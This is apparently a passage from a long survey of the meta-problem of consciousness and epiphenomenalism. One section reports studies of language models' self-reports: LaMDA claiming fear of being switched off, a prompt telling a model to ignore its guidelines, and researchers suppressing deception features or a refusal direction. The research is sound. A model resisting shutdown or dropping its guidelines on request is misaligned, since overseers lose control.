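Bafflement about consciousness may come from the history of ideas if only people who have read Descartes feel it, but it more probably comes from how brains work if people everywhere do. Chalmers sorts the main intuitions into four groups: that brain processes do not explain experience, that experience is not physical, that it gives people knowledge they could not get in any other way, and that zombies and swapped colours are possible.

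There is little direct evidence about how common these intuitions are. In the most recent study Chalmers cites, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) asked people which phenomena are hard for science to explain. Participants rated phenomena as relatively hard to explain if they involve subjective experience or if only the person concerned can observe them directly. Of the studies he cites, this one comes closest to measuring bafflement, although someone can expect science to struggle to explain something without thinking it is nonphysical.

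In a survey of professional philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. Asked about zombies, 36% thought them conceivable but impossible, 16% thought them inconceivable and 23% thought them possible. (Chalmers's 2018 summary prints "impossible" for the last group, evidently by mistake.) These are considered views, and a physicalist may feel the pull of dualism but overrule it, so the survey may understate how many philosophers feel that pull.

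Chudek and colleagues (2013) found cross-cultural evidence that people do not merely learn dualism from those around them, but they asked whether a self could move from one body to another, which is a different question from whether the look of red is hard to explain. Sytsma and Machery (2010) found that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that non-philosophers have no single concept of experience that covers both. Chalmers replies that "see" often means only detecting something, whereas "pain" usually means the feeling. If Sytsma and Machery are right, the general puzzle about consciousness may come partly from philosophical training, though someone could still be puzzled by pain alone.

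In 2018 Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people can conceive of zombies or think that Mary learns something when she leaves her room. He assumes that most people share the basis of these intuitions. Some people with ordinary experience are not baffled at all. If having qualia makes people baffled, Elitzur also needs to explain why it does not always do so.

### Knowing that it looks red but not why

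One proposed mechanism starts from Chalmers's example of a machine that sees a red tricycle but has no access to the details of its own sensors. The machine could be a robot with a camera, a speech system and an internal record of its own states. When someone asks why it says there is a tricycle ahead, it can cite its visual state, but it can give no further reason for thinking that it is in that state. If the robot must give reasons for what it says, it will treat the state as something it knows directly. It can also tell its "red" state from its "blue" state but cannot say how they differ.

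This explains why people say that red "just looks red", why they feel so sure of it, and why nobody discovers neurons by introspection. But it applies equally to beliefs. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France knows directly that she believes it and has no idea how her brain stores the belief, yet few people find this deeply mysterious.

Something can also fail to seem physical without seeming non-physical. David Armstrong compared dualists to the audience of a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she appears to have none. But Chalmers points out that people often see someone whose head is out of view without thinking she is headless. Few people know how their computers run programs, and the programs don't seem non-physical to them.

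Chalmers suggests that the difference lies in a sense of acquaintance. People feel that an experience is simply present to them and that introspection reveals its whole nature. Someone who thinks she sees the whole nature of her sadness, and finds no neurons in it, will naturally conclude that it contains none. A complete solution would then have to explain why the brain produces this sense for sadness and not for beliefs about Paris.

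### Simple labels for complicated states

The philosopher Derk Pereboom and others propose that the brain labels its own states with qualities they do not have. The idea comes from colour vision, which Jackson also describes as making complicated patterns of reflected light seem simple. An animal needs to know which surfaces are alike, but its visual system has little access to the physical details. It is more efficient for the system to give each surface a position on three scales, one from red to green, one from blue to yellow and one for brightness. These scales are independent of the brain's scales for size and position, so colours seem to be simple qualities unlike anything else in the object. Richard Hall calls such colours dummy properties, because the system works even if nothing has them.

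The brain also needs to keep track of which of its own states are alike, but it has no access to the neurons involved. On this proposal, it gives these states simple labels as well. When Alice reflects on her sadness, she finds the label, which describes a simple quality rather than neurons. So she reports that her sadness has a quality that neuroscience leaves out.

This proposal explains more than the robot's lack of access does, because it accounts for why there seems to be something extra and not merely something unexplained. It may also explain why beliefs are less puzzling, since the brain can identify a belief by its content, such as the cat's being on the mat, and needs no new quality to label it. However, many philosophers think that introspection finds only an awareness of the green of a leaf, and no mental quality of green. If they are right, Alice's puzzlement concerns awareness,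 which the labels do not describe. The proposal also does not answer Kammerer's question of why people find illusionism so much harder to accept than the idea that colours are illusory.

### Graziano's attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2013) argues that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention, the process by which it strengthens some signals at the expense of others. He calls this model the attention schema. It leaves out the competition between signals and represents only that the person is aware of something, such as an apple. When someone asks her about the apple, her answer draws on the model, so she says that she is aware of it but cannot say what the awareness is made of.

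Chalmers thinks Graziano says surprisingly little about why anyone would find this awareness puzzling. Graziano writes that the model describes awareness as "ethereal", but he barely explains why it should. Leaving out physical detail isn't enough, since a map of an underground railway leaves out the rails and passengers don't conclude that there are none. Chalmers also doubts that attention is what the brain is simplifying, since people seem to be aware of things they are not attending to. He prefers to say that the model simplifies perception, or mental representation in general. But the brain presumably simplifies belief too, so he again has to appeal to the sense of acquaintance to explain why perception puzzles us more than belief does.

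His own tentative solution combines these ideas. He proposes that the brain represents itself as standing in a simple relation, awareness, to simple qualities, and as knowing this directly. He concedes that this is in some ways closer to a fuller description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

Muehlhauser and Shlegeris have turned some of the principles into a small program built around a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from premises. The program produces a few statements with the same structure as human reports about experience. Because the two chose the principles to produce such statements, the program is poor evidence about what happens in brains, but it does show that some statements of this kind can follow from simple rules.

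Nobody has yet traced a report of bafflement to its cause in a human brain, but these proposals count against Elitzur's claim that no error could produce one. They do not explain why a brain would describe its own states in one way rather than another. Neuroscientists already ask this kind of question about vision and memory, so this gap gives little reason to expect a non-physical answer.

The meta-problem is also a test for theories of consciousness. Chalmers argues that a mechanism that is the basis of experience should play a central part in producing judgments about experience. Integrated information theory has trouble here because it implies that any system with highly integrated information could be simulated by a computer that has none and makes the same reports, so the integration seems unnecessary for explaining them. Theories that tie consciousness to living tissue have a similar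 problem if a silicon copy of Alice's brain would write the same paper. Defenders can answer that integration or tissue causes the reports in humans even though something else could have caused them. Global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when the brain makes its information widely available, does better with ordinary reports, because people can only report information that reaches their speech systems, but it doesn't obviously explain why they find the information puzzling.

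### Asking a computer what red is

If computation is enough to produce bafflement, a computer should be able to show it. Elitzur proposes a test for a future machine that can pass for a human in conversation. He calls the machine Charmless, the name he also gives to Chalmers's zombie twin, and has someone ask it, "What is red?"

Charmless might answer that red is the colour it perceives when light with a wavelength of 700 nanometres strikes its detector, and then describe the signals that follow. Elitzur would conclude that the machine has no qualia. But if Charmless added that this description leaves out something about its subjective experience of red that it cannot communicate, and that it cannot tell whether the questioner's red is its own blue, Elitzur would conclude that it has qualia. He would draw this conclusion only if nobody had programmed the machine to express bafflement or deliberately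 made it misperceive its own states. Since people built Charmless, he thinks they could rule out every cause of its bafflement except qualia.

Reports of bafflement could have an accidental cause even if they have no deliberate one. The robot with the camera shows how such a cause might arise. Its engineers wanted it to name colours and keep track of its own states, and gave no thought to philosophy.

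A worse problem is that a digital computer's answer already has a complete cause in its program, input and circuits. Engineers could record each step and trace the baffled words back to the question. A baffled Charmless would come close, at least for one system, to the proof that Elitzur said would convince him of physicalism. So the result he would count as evidence of qualia would supply the kind of explanation he says cannot exist. To show that qualia had caused the answer, he would need to find a step where the machine departed from its program.

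An identity theorist could accept that Charmless has qualia, because she could identify them with processes in its circuits. Closure would still be true.

The plain answer about wavelengths would not tell Elitzur much either. In proposing a "non-Turing test" (2014), Victor Argonov argued that a deterministic machine is conscious if it makes philosophical judgments about the puzzling features of consciousness without having had any philosophical knowledge built in or having heard such discussions while learning. He draws no conclusion about a machine that makes no such judgments, because it may not be clever enough to make them.

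The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a similar test in 2017. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) describes how developers would "box in" an AI, for example by keeping it away from large parts of the internet, and see whether it tended to talk about its own experience or philosophise about consciousness. Chalmers advises caution about all such tests, because most people would deny that Muehlhauser and Shlegeris's small program is conscious. This matters less for the argument about closure, because a machine that reached bafflement by computing alone would show that physical processes can be enough to produce it, whether or not the machine felt anything.

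### Chips that have to follow their program

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) argue in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* that chip makers have prevented qualia from steering a computer the way interactionists think they steer a brain. Engineers use simulations and formal proofs to check that a chip's design meets its specification, then test the manufactured chips. Error correction suppresses many of the deviations that remain.

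Kleiner and Ludwig call something dynamically relevant if it makes a difference to how a system changes over time, compared with what a given theory predicts. Their example is a theory of how a car moves that takes no account of its contents. A heavy box in the boot changes the car's path, so it is dynamically relevant, but the colour of the seats is not. For consciousness, let k_T be the course of events that a physical theory T predicts for a system. Let k_M be the course that a theory of consciousness M predicts, and k_M|_T its physical part. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to M if and only if

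S is conscious in k_M ⇒ k_M|_T ≠ k_T

In words, a conscious system never does exactly what physical theory alone predicts.

Kleiner and Ludwig take T to be quantum theory and suppose that an AI system is conscious. The checks on its chips ensure that both what actually happens in them and what quantum theory predicts amount to the specified computation. They assume that whether an AI is conscious depends only on its computation, so the system would also be conscious if it behaved as quantum theory predicts. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system behaves as quantum theory predicts. They conclude that either consciousness is not dynamically relevant or AI systems are not conscious.

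If experience breaks closure, it affects how physical systems change over time. Elitzur's dualism therefore implies that no computer with properly checked chips is conscious, so his test could never give the positive result he describes. He could reply that a particular chip might have experiences that the computation does not determine. But if those experiences had no effect on the computation, they could not change the computer's answer.

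The theorem is less troubling for physicalists. To extend it from quantum theory to higher-level theories such as neuroscience, Kleiner and Ludwig argue that whatever makes a difference relative to a higher-level theory also makes one relative to quantum theory. Their own car example contradicts this. The box makes a difference relative to a theory that ignores luggage, but not relative to a physics that includes the box's mass. Similarly, an identity theorist can say that experience makes a difference relative to a crude theory of the brain but none relative to complete physics. She can then hold that experience matters and that a computer could have it.

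Kleiner and Ludwig accept that the checks are imperfect, but they expect the remaining errors to be random, whereas the effects of experience should be systematic. They also consider chips that process information probabilistically. In these chips, consciousness could influence which outcome occurs as long as it didn't change the probabilities, but they doubt that this is enough. Quantum computers might leave more room for consciousness to have an effect if it is related to measurement.

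### What language models have read

Computers already produce statements about their own experience. A language model is a program that engineers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations in which the company's LaMDA model produced claims that it was conscious and deeply afraid of being switched off.

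LaMDA does not meet Elitzur's condition. Chalmers (2023) points out in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that its training text included a great deal of human talk about consciousness, while Schneider and Turner's test requires that a system not learn from such talk. LaMDA learned to continue human writing, in which people say that they are conscious and afraid of dying, so it could say the same without being told to, like a zombie who grew up among humans.

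Companies then train their models further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the effect of each stage in two families of models whose developers had released intermediate versions. She compared 66 versions from the first stage of training and three from later stages, using 40 test items and about 90,000 samples of output. She also found that the phrase "As an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a proxy for the text on which OLMo 2 first trained, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations its developers used next.

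The finished model gave different answers to what was nearly the same question. Šekrst put each of these to it 25 times:

| Prompt | Said it was conscious | Denied it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same, in one word and without hedging | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| The same, ignoring its guidelines | 19 | 6 | 0 |

When she asked the model for diary entries in its own voice, 24 of 25 described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. Chat programs insert hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Without these markers, the share of direct questions that produced a claim to be conscious rose from 8% to 32.4%.

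Šekrst argues that a machine's report is evidence about its inner state only if the report is about that machine and the state helped to produce it. The second condition is close to the report premise. She found no sign that the models' statements about consciousness met it, including their denials, which developers trained them to produce. She leaves open whether some inner state contributes, because humans also learn to talk about feelings. The models she studied were also very small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

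### Whether the models' denials are lies

Larger models may behave differently. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own processing, for example by focusing on focus itself, and then asked them about experience. The models tended to report having it, but almost always denied it under control prompts. The researchers also altered a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When they suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play, the model almost always claimed experience, and when they strengthened those features, it denied experience again. One reading is that the usual denials of experience are a performance.

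Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested this reading more directly. They asked models from three families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, more than a hundred questions of the form "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general. They then trained classifiers on the models' internal activity during questions with known answers, to estimate which answer a model represented as true even when it gave the other one.

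On 51 general questions, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself. The most reliable classifier gave 0.98 and 0.07, so it found no hidden "yes". It did detect untruthful answers when the model denied knowing about fraud and hacking. Two other classifiers gave less clear results, but these were easily skewed when Kaiser and Enderby told the model to answer "yes" to everything.

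In a version of the test that let Qwen reason first, a prompt like the one Berg and colleagues used raised its probability of answering "yes" to questions about itself from 0.05 to 0.31. Most of the rise came from a few questions, such as whether it could attend to its own mental states. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the deception features may change what a model represents as true instead of stopping it from lying. An honest denial could still be wrong, because the model may not have accurate information about its own experience.

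These experiments test whether models claim to have experience, not whether they are baffled by it. A model could answer "yes" to every question without finding anything hard to explain.

### Reports that depend on an inner state

Other researchers have looked for cases in which a model's report depends on the state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity during ordinary text. The difference was a pattern that represented capitals. In another conversation, he told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. In one trial, the model said that it did and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

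Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two best models, detected and named such concepts about 20% of the time under the best settings. They did so before the injected concept had affected their visible output, so they could not have inferred it from that output. Lindsey warns that the ability is unreliable and that the rest of the models' output about the injected thought may be made up. He makes no claim about subjective experience.

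*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters, comes to report that a concept has been injected into its activity. Some internal features respond when the injected pattern disturbs that activity, and they suppress other features that would produce the answer "no". The model gains this ability only in later training. Before that, it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The finished model detected 10.8% of injected concepts at one setting, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection.

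So a machine can report on an inner state because it is in that state, and researchers can trace part of the process and find only computation. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. Models therefore have some access to their states but little access to how those states arise, like the robot that sees the tricycle. That makes Chalmers's first mechanism more credible as a description of a possible machine. But the researchers had told the models to look for injected thoughts, and Gemma did worse when they only asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Neither study found a model that became puzzled about its states unprompted.

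### A model that has never read about consciousness

The next step is to train a model on text that never mentions consciousness and see whether it raises the problem on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described such an experiment in a 2023 interview and credited the idea to his colleague Ilya Sutskever. No published study appears to have done it. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, tried WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia has articles on consciousness and WikiBERT cannot write text of its own. The smaller of the two Pythia models in her other study came before chatbots were common, and only 62 of 42,500 samples of its output contained a first-person statement that the speaker was an AI, all accidental. Its training data still included plenty of human writing about experience.

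Šekrst thinks developers would have to remove from the training data every mention of subjective experience, thinking, understanding and perception, as well as the word "consciousness", and little human writing would be left. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* raises the same difficulty for Schneider and Turner's test, since a system cut off from so much philosophy, science and literature might never acquire the vocabulary to express bafflement. Developers might get round this by letting machines develop a language among themselves by talking about objects they can see, as Flanagan and Polger imagined their zombies doing.

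Suppose a machine raised in this way said that its red might be another machine's blue and that no description of its circuits would settle the matter. Engineers could trace the statement back through the machine's computations, which would provide the physical explanation Elitzur thinks is impossible. A machine that never said this would give him some support, but only if it was intelligent, could represent its own states and had words for them. Even then, human brains might contain a mechanism that the machine's designers had left out.

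## Whether a report can express an experience that did not cause it

Suppose neuroscientists trace Alice's paper to some physical process in her brain, and her sadness is neither part of that process nor one of its causes. Epiphenomenalists think that something like this is true of everyone. They still want to say that Alice knows she is sad and that her paper is about her sadness. Their critics reply that if the sadness had no effect on her words, she has not written about it, or at least cannot know that what she writes is true. Kleiner's suggestion that people may only appear to express facts about their experience would then apply to everyone who reports an experience.

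### Three meanings of "express"

Someone who says that a report expresses an experience may mean that the experience caused the report, that the report is about the experience, or that the report is good evidence of it. A blush expresses embarrassment in the first sense, because embarrassment causes it, although a blush is not about anything. "There is no largest prime number" expresses a fact about numbers in the second sense, although numbers presumably cause nothing. A flash of lightning is good evidence that thunder is coming, although the thunder did not cause the flash and the flash is not about the thunder.

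Closure concerns only causes, so reports count against it only if experience caused them. Anyone who argues directly from "people express their experiences in speech" to "experience acts on matter" therefore shifts from one meaning of "express", on which words convey an experience, to another, on which the experience causes the words. The argument needs a principle connecting the two. The usual one is that words can be about an experience, or convey knowledge of it, only if the experience helped to cause them.

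If this principle is true, interactionists can argue for the report premise without assuming that closure is false. Anyone who knows about her own experience and can talk about it would have to agree that experience causes some of what she says. Physicalists can accept the principle too, so it counts mainly against epiphenomenalists.

### The self-stultification objection

Philosophers call the argument from this principle the self-stultification objection, because it implies that nobody could know epiphenomenalism to be true. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, takes its basic form from William Robinson, a philosopher who defends epiphenomenalism:

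1. A report that someone has a certain kind of experience can express knowledge only if the experience helped to cause the report.
2. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences do not help to cause reports of them.
3. So, according to epiphenomenalism, such reports cannot express knowledge.

Epiphenomenalists cannot deny the second step, so they have to deny the first. If the first step is true, they lose their reasons for their own view. They believe that the brain produces experience partly because people report pain after injuries. Many of them also believe that experience is nonphysical because Mary seems to learn something when she leaves her room. Strøm-Hansen points out that both beliefs depend on trusting what people report.

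Sydney Shoemaker gave a version in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) that does not need the first step. He was arguing against the idea that something could work just as a person does and have no experience. Chalmers's *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003) restates the argument for exact physical duplicates, which makes it harder for Chalmers to answer. Yetter-Chappell's *Dualism all the way down* (2022) illustrates it with a mosquito bite. A woman scratches her leg and says, "Itchiness feels like this," and her zombie twin says it too. The twin seems to have the same belief, formed in the same way, but her belief is false and she has no good grounds for it. If this way of forming a belief gives the twin no grounds, it is hard to see how it could give the woman any.

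One could reply that the twin does not share the woman's belief, because the twin has no itch to think about. In work from 2005 and 2008, Robert Kirk asked what puts the woman in a position to think about her itch if the itch has no effects. The existence of a quale is not enough, because if a red quale suddenly appeared in a world of zombies, none of them would become aware of it. Kirk suggested that an epiphenomenalist would have to say that people are aware of the qualia that their own brains cause and that match the structure of their brain processes.

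Kirk then imagined that those same brain processes also produce minute electrical currents, which match the processes in structure but have no effects. Nobody would notice these currents, remember them or compare them. The brain is the same in both cases, and it causes the currents just as it causes the qualia. Changing what the currents are like in themselves would not help anyone notice them. Kirk concluded that if epiphenomenalism were true, people would be as cut off from their qualia as from the currents.

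Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that epiphenomenalists cannot have evidence for laws that their own view requires, even granting that people know what they are experiencing at each moment. Robinson sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). Epiphenomenalists claim that there are laws by which certain brain events produce certain experiences. Evidence for a law has to come from many occasions, so people must rely on memory. But if epiphenomenalism is true, past experiences had no effect on anyone's memory, and people would seem to remember the same pains even if they had felt something else or nothing.

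### An experience inside a belief

In 1996 Chalmers answered that simply having an experience justifies beliefs about it. In 2003 he largely replaced this with a theory of what such beliefs consist of. He assumes epiphenomenalism for the sake of argument because it makes the objection hardest to answer, but he does not endorse it.

Chalmers argued against Perry that when Mary sees her first tomato, she can not only point to the quality of her experience but also attend to it and form a concept of what it is like. On his theory, the experience supplies part of the content of this concept, which he calls *R*. If she thinks "this quality is *R*", she cannot be wrong, because the quality she is attending to is the one that gives *R* its content. She still learns something from the thought, since nothing she knew beforehand ruled out a different quality.

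Chalmers also imagines Inverted Mary, a physical duplicate to whom red things look the way green things look to Mary. The two women say the same words on leaving their rooms, but they learn different things. Zombie Mary learns no new fact. She has no experience to give her concept content, so Chalmers thinks the concept is empty. Her belief is therefore different from Mary's, and Shoemaker's argument fails because it assumes that the twins believe the same thing.

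Chalmers thinks that an experience is more closely connected to the belief about it by being part of that belief than by causing it. This also gives him a reply to anyone who insists that the experience must cause the belief. Maung, who defends the same kind of answer, compares it to quotation. A sentence that quotes a phrase contains the phrase, so nothing has to carry the phrase to the sentence.

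People cannot do this with their height. Someone who tries to form a concept of her own height can think "my height, whatever it is" or use her impression of how tall she is, which may be mistaken. Chalmers infers that people are acquainted with their experiences but not with their height, and that this acquaintance both makes concepts like *R* possible and justifies beliefs that use them. Some physicalists also use acquaintance to explain what Mary learns. In *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism*, Gertler (2019) argues that this casts doubt on two claims often made for physicalism, one about its simplicity and one about mental causation.

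Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, objects that "acquaintance" is little more than a name for whatever justifies beliefs about experience. He also argues that having an experience is not enough to justify a judgement about it. At a technical museum in Oslo, visitors tried to line up two markers with one eye closed, and did better when they paid careful attention. Koksvik thinks what they saw was the same either way, so the hasty judgements were unjustified even though the visitors had the experiences they were judging.

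These mistakes do not refute Chalmers's later theory, which rules out error only in beliefs that contain the experience itself. Someone who expects a burn and calls a cold touch hot is applying a concept she already had. But most beliefs about experience can be mistaken in this way. Chalmers thinks they can be justified by inference from beliefs that contain the experience.

Koksvik prefers the view that experiences cause justified beliefs about them. Chalmers objected in 1996 that people are certain they are conscious, whereas a causal link could always be missing without anyone noticing. Koksvik replies that it does not matter which experience helped to cause the bare judgement "I am conscious", or how. If experiences are always among the causes of people's judgements, this judgement cannot be false.

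Koksvik also finds it hard to believe that two people could have different beliefs without this ever affecting what they do. Suppose that before Mary's first release, someone gives her a drug that swaps red and green in her experience, and it wears off when she is back in her room. Koksvik thinks she would behave differently on her second release than if she had never taken it. An epiphenomenalist can agree, because drugs affect the brain, and the lasting changes in Mary's brain can explain her behaviour. Mary and Inverted Mary are a harder case for the epiphenomenalist, because their brains are exactly alike. Both say, "So that's what red looks like!", and the difference between their beliefs has no effect on what they say.

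### Subjects that consist of experience

Yetter-Chappell accepts most of Chalmers's answer but thinks it leaves Kirk's question open. An epiphenomenalist has to explain why a woman's own itch can be part of her thoughts but someone else's itch or a teacup cannot.

The objection assumes that people are physical creatures, that their beliefs are brain states, and that qualia affect nothing physical. If so, qualia can have no bearing on people or their beliefs. Yetter-Chappell replies that a dualist should reject the first two assumptions. On her view, the subject who feels and thinks consists at least partly of experiences, which the brain generates. The woman's itch is part of both her and her state of noticing it, so she can notice it without its having any effect on her.

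Kirk's currents can exist without anyone experiencing them, whereas a quale is by nature an experience that somebody has. Someone could still define a larger object made up of the woman and her currents, and ask why that object is not aware of the currents. Yetter-Chappell answers that an object made up of a mind and the Eiffel Tower would not be aware of the Eiffel Tower either.

She still has to explain what unites a person's experiences. When someone sees a cardinal, different brain processes handle its red colour, its shape and perhaps its tweeting. If experiences have no effects on each other, it is unclear what joins them in one mind. She suggests that the laws connecting brain and experience apply to the brain's activity as a whole and produce a single experience of the bird. She admits that a full defence of epiphenomenalism would need to work this out.

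This is a good answer to the charge that epiphenomenalists contradict themselves, which is all Yetter-Chappell sets out to rebut. But it gives people who do not already accept dualism no reason to think of themselves in this way. On the simpler version of her view, the brain generates the subject but is not part of the subject, which has the strange consequence that Alice's brain typed the paper and Alice did not. Yetter-Chappell also allows a broader version in which the brain is part of the person, so Alice did type it, though not because of how she felt.

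Bafflement reports face a further problem. If Alice thinks "I feel this", her sadness can be part of the thought and guarantee that it is true. But her paper also claims that the sadness is more than a process in her brain. An identity theorist could have the same feeling, make it part of her own thought and still deny this claim, so having the feeling does not settle who is right.

Yetter-Chappell accepts that the truth of dualism does not cause her to be a dualist. She thinks that concepts like *R* make the nature of an experience available to us, which a causal link could never do. But she also accepts that a person's brain could make that person think "pain is good" while a terrible pain was part of the thought. So someone can be wrong about the nature of an experience even when it is part of their thought.

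### The barometer

A barometer's needle falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. The storm does not move the needle, but someone looking at the needle can still learn that a storm is probably coming.

Robinson answers the self-stultification objection in the same way. Like Jackson in 1982, he thinks that the brain produces both a pain and the words "I am in pain". People would not normally say these words unless the brain event that causes the pain was taking place, so the words are good evidence of the pain. In *Knowing epiphenomena* (2006), he argues that knowledge of our own minds differs from knowledge of external things. In Strøm-Hansen's example, someone who sees a penguin in the bathtub knows it is there because the penguin helped to cause her belief. Robinson thinks philosophers have wrongly required the same causal link for knowledge of our own experiences.

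He also argued that the rule leads to an infinite regress, since a mental event would have to cause a second one for anyone to know about the first, the second would have to cause a third, and so on. Strøm-Hansen, who otherwise defends Robinson, rejects this argument because people can know about a pain by having a belief that the pain caused, without having to know about the belief.

Robinson has a better argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose interactionists are right, and a brain event causes a pain, which causes a second brain event, which causes a third, which leads to the report. Nothing in the third event shows whether the pain was a link in the chain or a side effect of the first event. Robinson thinks the third event is connected with knowledge of the pain because it would not have happened unless there had just been a pain, which is true whether the pain was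 a link or a side effect. He thinks causes matter to knowledge only because they secure this kind of dependence, though a critic can insist that the pain must also be among the causes.

The barometer example also suggests an answer to Shoemaker. In a world where low pressure never led to storms, the needle would still fall when the pressure dropped, but its fall would not be evidence of a storm. Barometers are still useful in our world because low pressure does lead to storms here. Similarly, a zombie's words would not be evidence of pain, but ours can be if the laws connecting brain and experience hold in our world.

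Dwayne Moore criticised this answer in 2012 with a thought experiment. A twig floating down a stream knocks two grains of sand off a rock, just where the stream forks. One grain comes to rest against the left bank, and the other floats a kilometre down the right-hand stream until a log catches it. The two events have a common cause, but the first is irrelevant to the second. Moore thought a pain would be equally irrelevant to a report that merely shares its cause.

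Strøm-Hansen replies that no law connects the places where the grains stop, whereas on Robinson's view the brain event always produces the pain, and the report never occurs without the brain event. Moore had considered a version in which one grain gets stuck only if the other does, and he still saw no relevant connection. But someone who knew this rule and saw the first grain get stuck could infer that the second had too. So Strøm-Hansen is right that the report can be evidence of the pain.

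Moore also asked how anyone could know that the necessary laws hold. Introspection does not reveal brain events, and even someone who watched her own brain in a scanner would find only that certain events and experiences had gone together so far. Strøm-Hansen answers that people can know things without being certain of them. (Moore's remaining objection was that the match would be a matter of luck even if the laws held, to which Strøm-Hansen replies that the laws of gravity might also have been different.)

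All scientists infer laws from past cases. Pauen's argument is more serious because he questions whether anyone has a record of those cases. Epiphenomenalists say that the brain stores a trace of the process that produced an experience, and later uses that trace to produce a similar experience. This explains how people could remember past pains if the laws hold, but it is not evidence that they hold.

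Alexander Staudacher replied to Pauen that physicists do physics even though nobody can prove she is not a brain in a vat. Robinson adds that physicalists face a similar puzzle. If memory depends on a brain process alone, our memories could not rule out that an experience is identical with that process together with a phase of the Moon. So epiphenomenalists can fairly say that others also have to take some things for granted.

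De Brigard (2014), in *Self-Stultification Objection*, describes many of Robinson's arguments as attempts to shift the burden of proof by showing that rival theories are no better off. De Brigard tries to shift it back. Even if Robinson's comparison is sound, it shows only that the objection is not a special problem for epiphenomenalists.

### What the spoken words are about

A barometer's falling needle is evidence of a storm without being about storms. The word "stormy" on the dial is about storms because of how people use the word. Robinson's answer therefore explains how a report can be good evidence of a pain, but not what makes the report about the pain. The brain event is at least as good a candidate for what the report is about, since it occurs whenever the pain does and also causes the report. Strøm-Hansen sees no obstacle to saying that the report refers to the pain, but he does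 not explain what makes it do so.

Robinson adds an account of how people learn words for sensations. A child hears adults say "red" when red things are around, and her brain comes to connect the word with the brain events that red things cause. Those brain events also cause her experience of red, so she will normally use the word when she has that experience. This explains why people use the word reliably. But a zombie child would learn the word in the same way, and would have no experience for it to be about.

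Chalmers offers a way for words to be about experience without any causal link. He suggests that "red", as a word for experiences, may mean something like "the quality that red things usually cause in normal people around here". People can talk about the first child born in 2150, who has had no effect on anybody yet, because a description can pick out whatever fits it. Similarly, the description of red picks out a quale if there is one, and otherwise nothing. The description leaves out the content that Mary's concept *R* gets from her experience, and Chalmers admits that this content is difficult to put into words.

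Chalmers's theory preserves both the public meaning of "red" and the private content of Mary's belief, but in different ways. It is less clear whether the theory preserves the whole of a bafflement report. Someone who says that no account of the brain explains "what red is like" seems to be trying to talk about what *R* captures. On this theory, she can have that thought and use words that refer to the same quality, but the part of the thought that depends on her experience does not help produce the words.

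John Foster pressed this difficulty in 1991. He could not see how the private meaning a speaker gives to a word could affect its public meaning if it had no influence on speech. Yetter-Chappell admits that the problem is worse on her own view. If all conscious thoughts consist of experience, then no conscious thought causes the words that seem to express it, whether those words are "This hurts" or "The tea is ready".

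Yetter-Chappell replies by asking what people need in order to communicate. One person's brain produces both the conscious thought that the tea is ready and the sentence "The tea is ready". The sound reaches another person, whose brain then produces the same conscious thought. The listener has understood what the speaker had in mind, and the speaker can count on this happening next time. Beyond that, she thinks the meaning of spoken words is a matter of convention. We can say that they mean what listeners take them to mean, what most members of the community would take them to mean, or what the speaker was thinking when the same brain state produced both the thought and the words.

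Under each of these conventions, Alice's paper can be about her sadness even though the sadness did not cause it. But the meaning of her words then depends on readers who have experiences of their own, or on a thought that accompanied the typing without guiding it. Most people hold the stronger belief that they choose their words because of what they are thinking and feeling, and Yetter-Chappell's answer does not preserve that belief.

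Epiphenomenalists like Robinson and Strøm-Hansen deny physical effects only to felt qualities, so they can say that beliefs are brain states and that Alice's beliefs cause her words. But if her belief that she is sad is just a brain state, a non-physical sadness cannot be part of it, and Chalmers's reason for thinking that she knows how she feels no longer applies. If the sadness is part of the belief, that part has no effect on what she writes.

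Interactionists do not have to choose, because they think that Alice's sadness affects both her belief and her typing. But a sentence is not always about what caused it. A blow to the head can make someone talk nonsense that is not about the blow. Yetter-Chappell notes that if experience acts on the brain, a pleasure could conceivably cause the thought "this is horrible". So interactionists also need something besides causation, such as the way people use the words, to explain why "sadness" means sadness.

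## Whether true reports would be a coincidence

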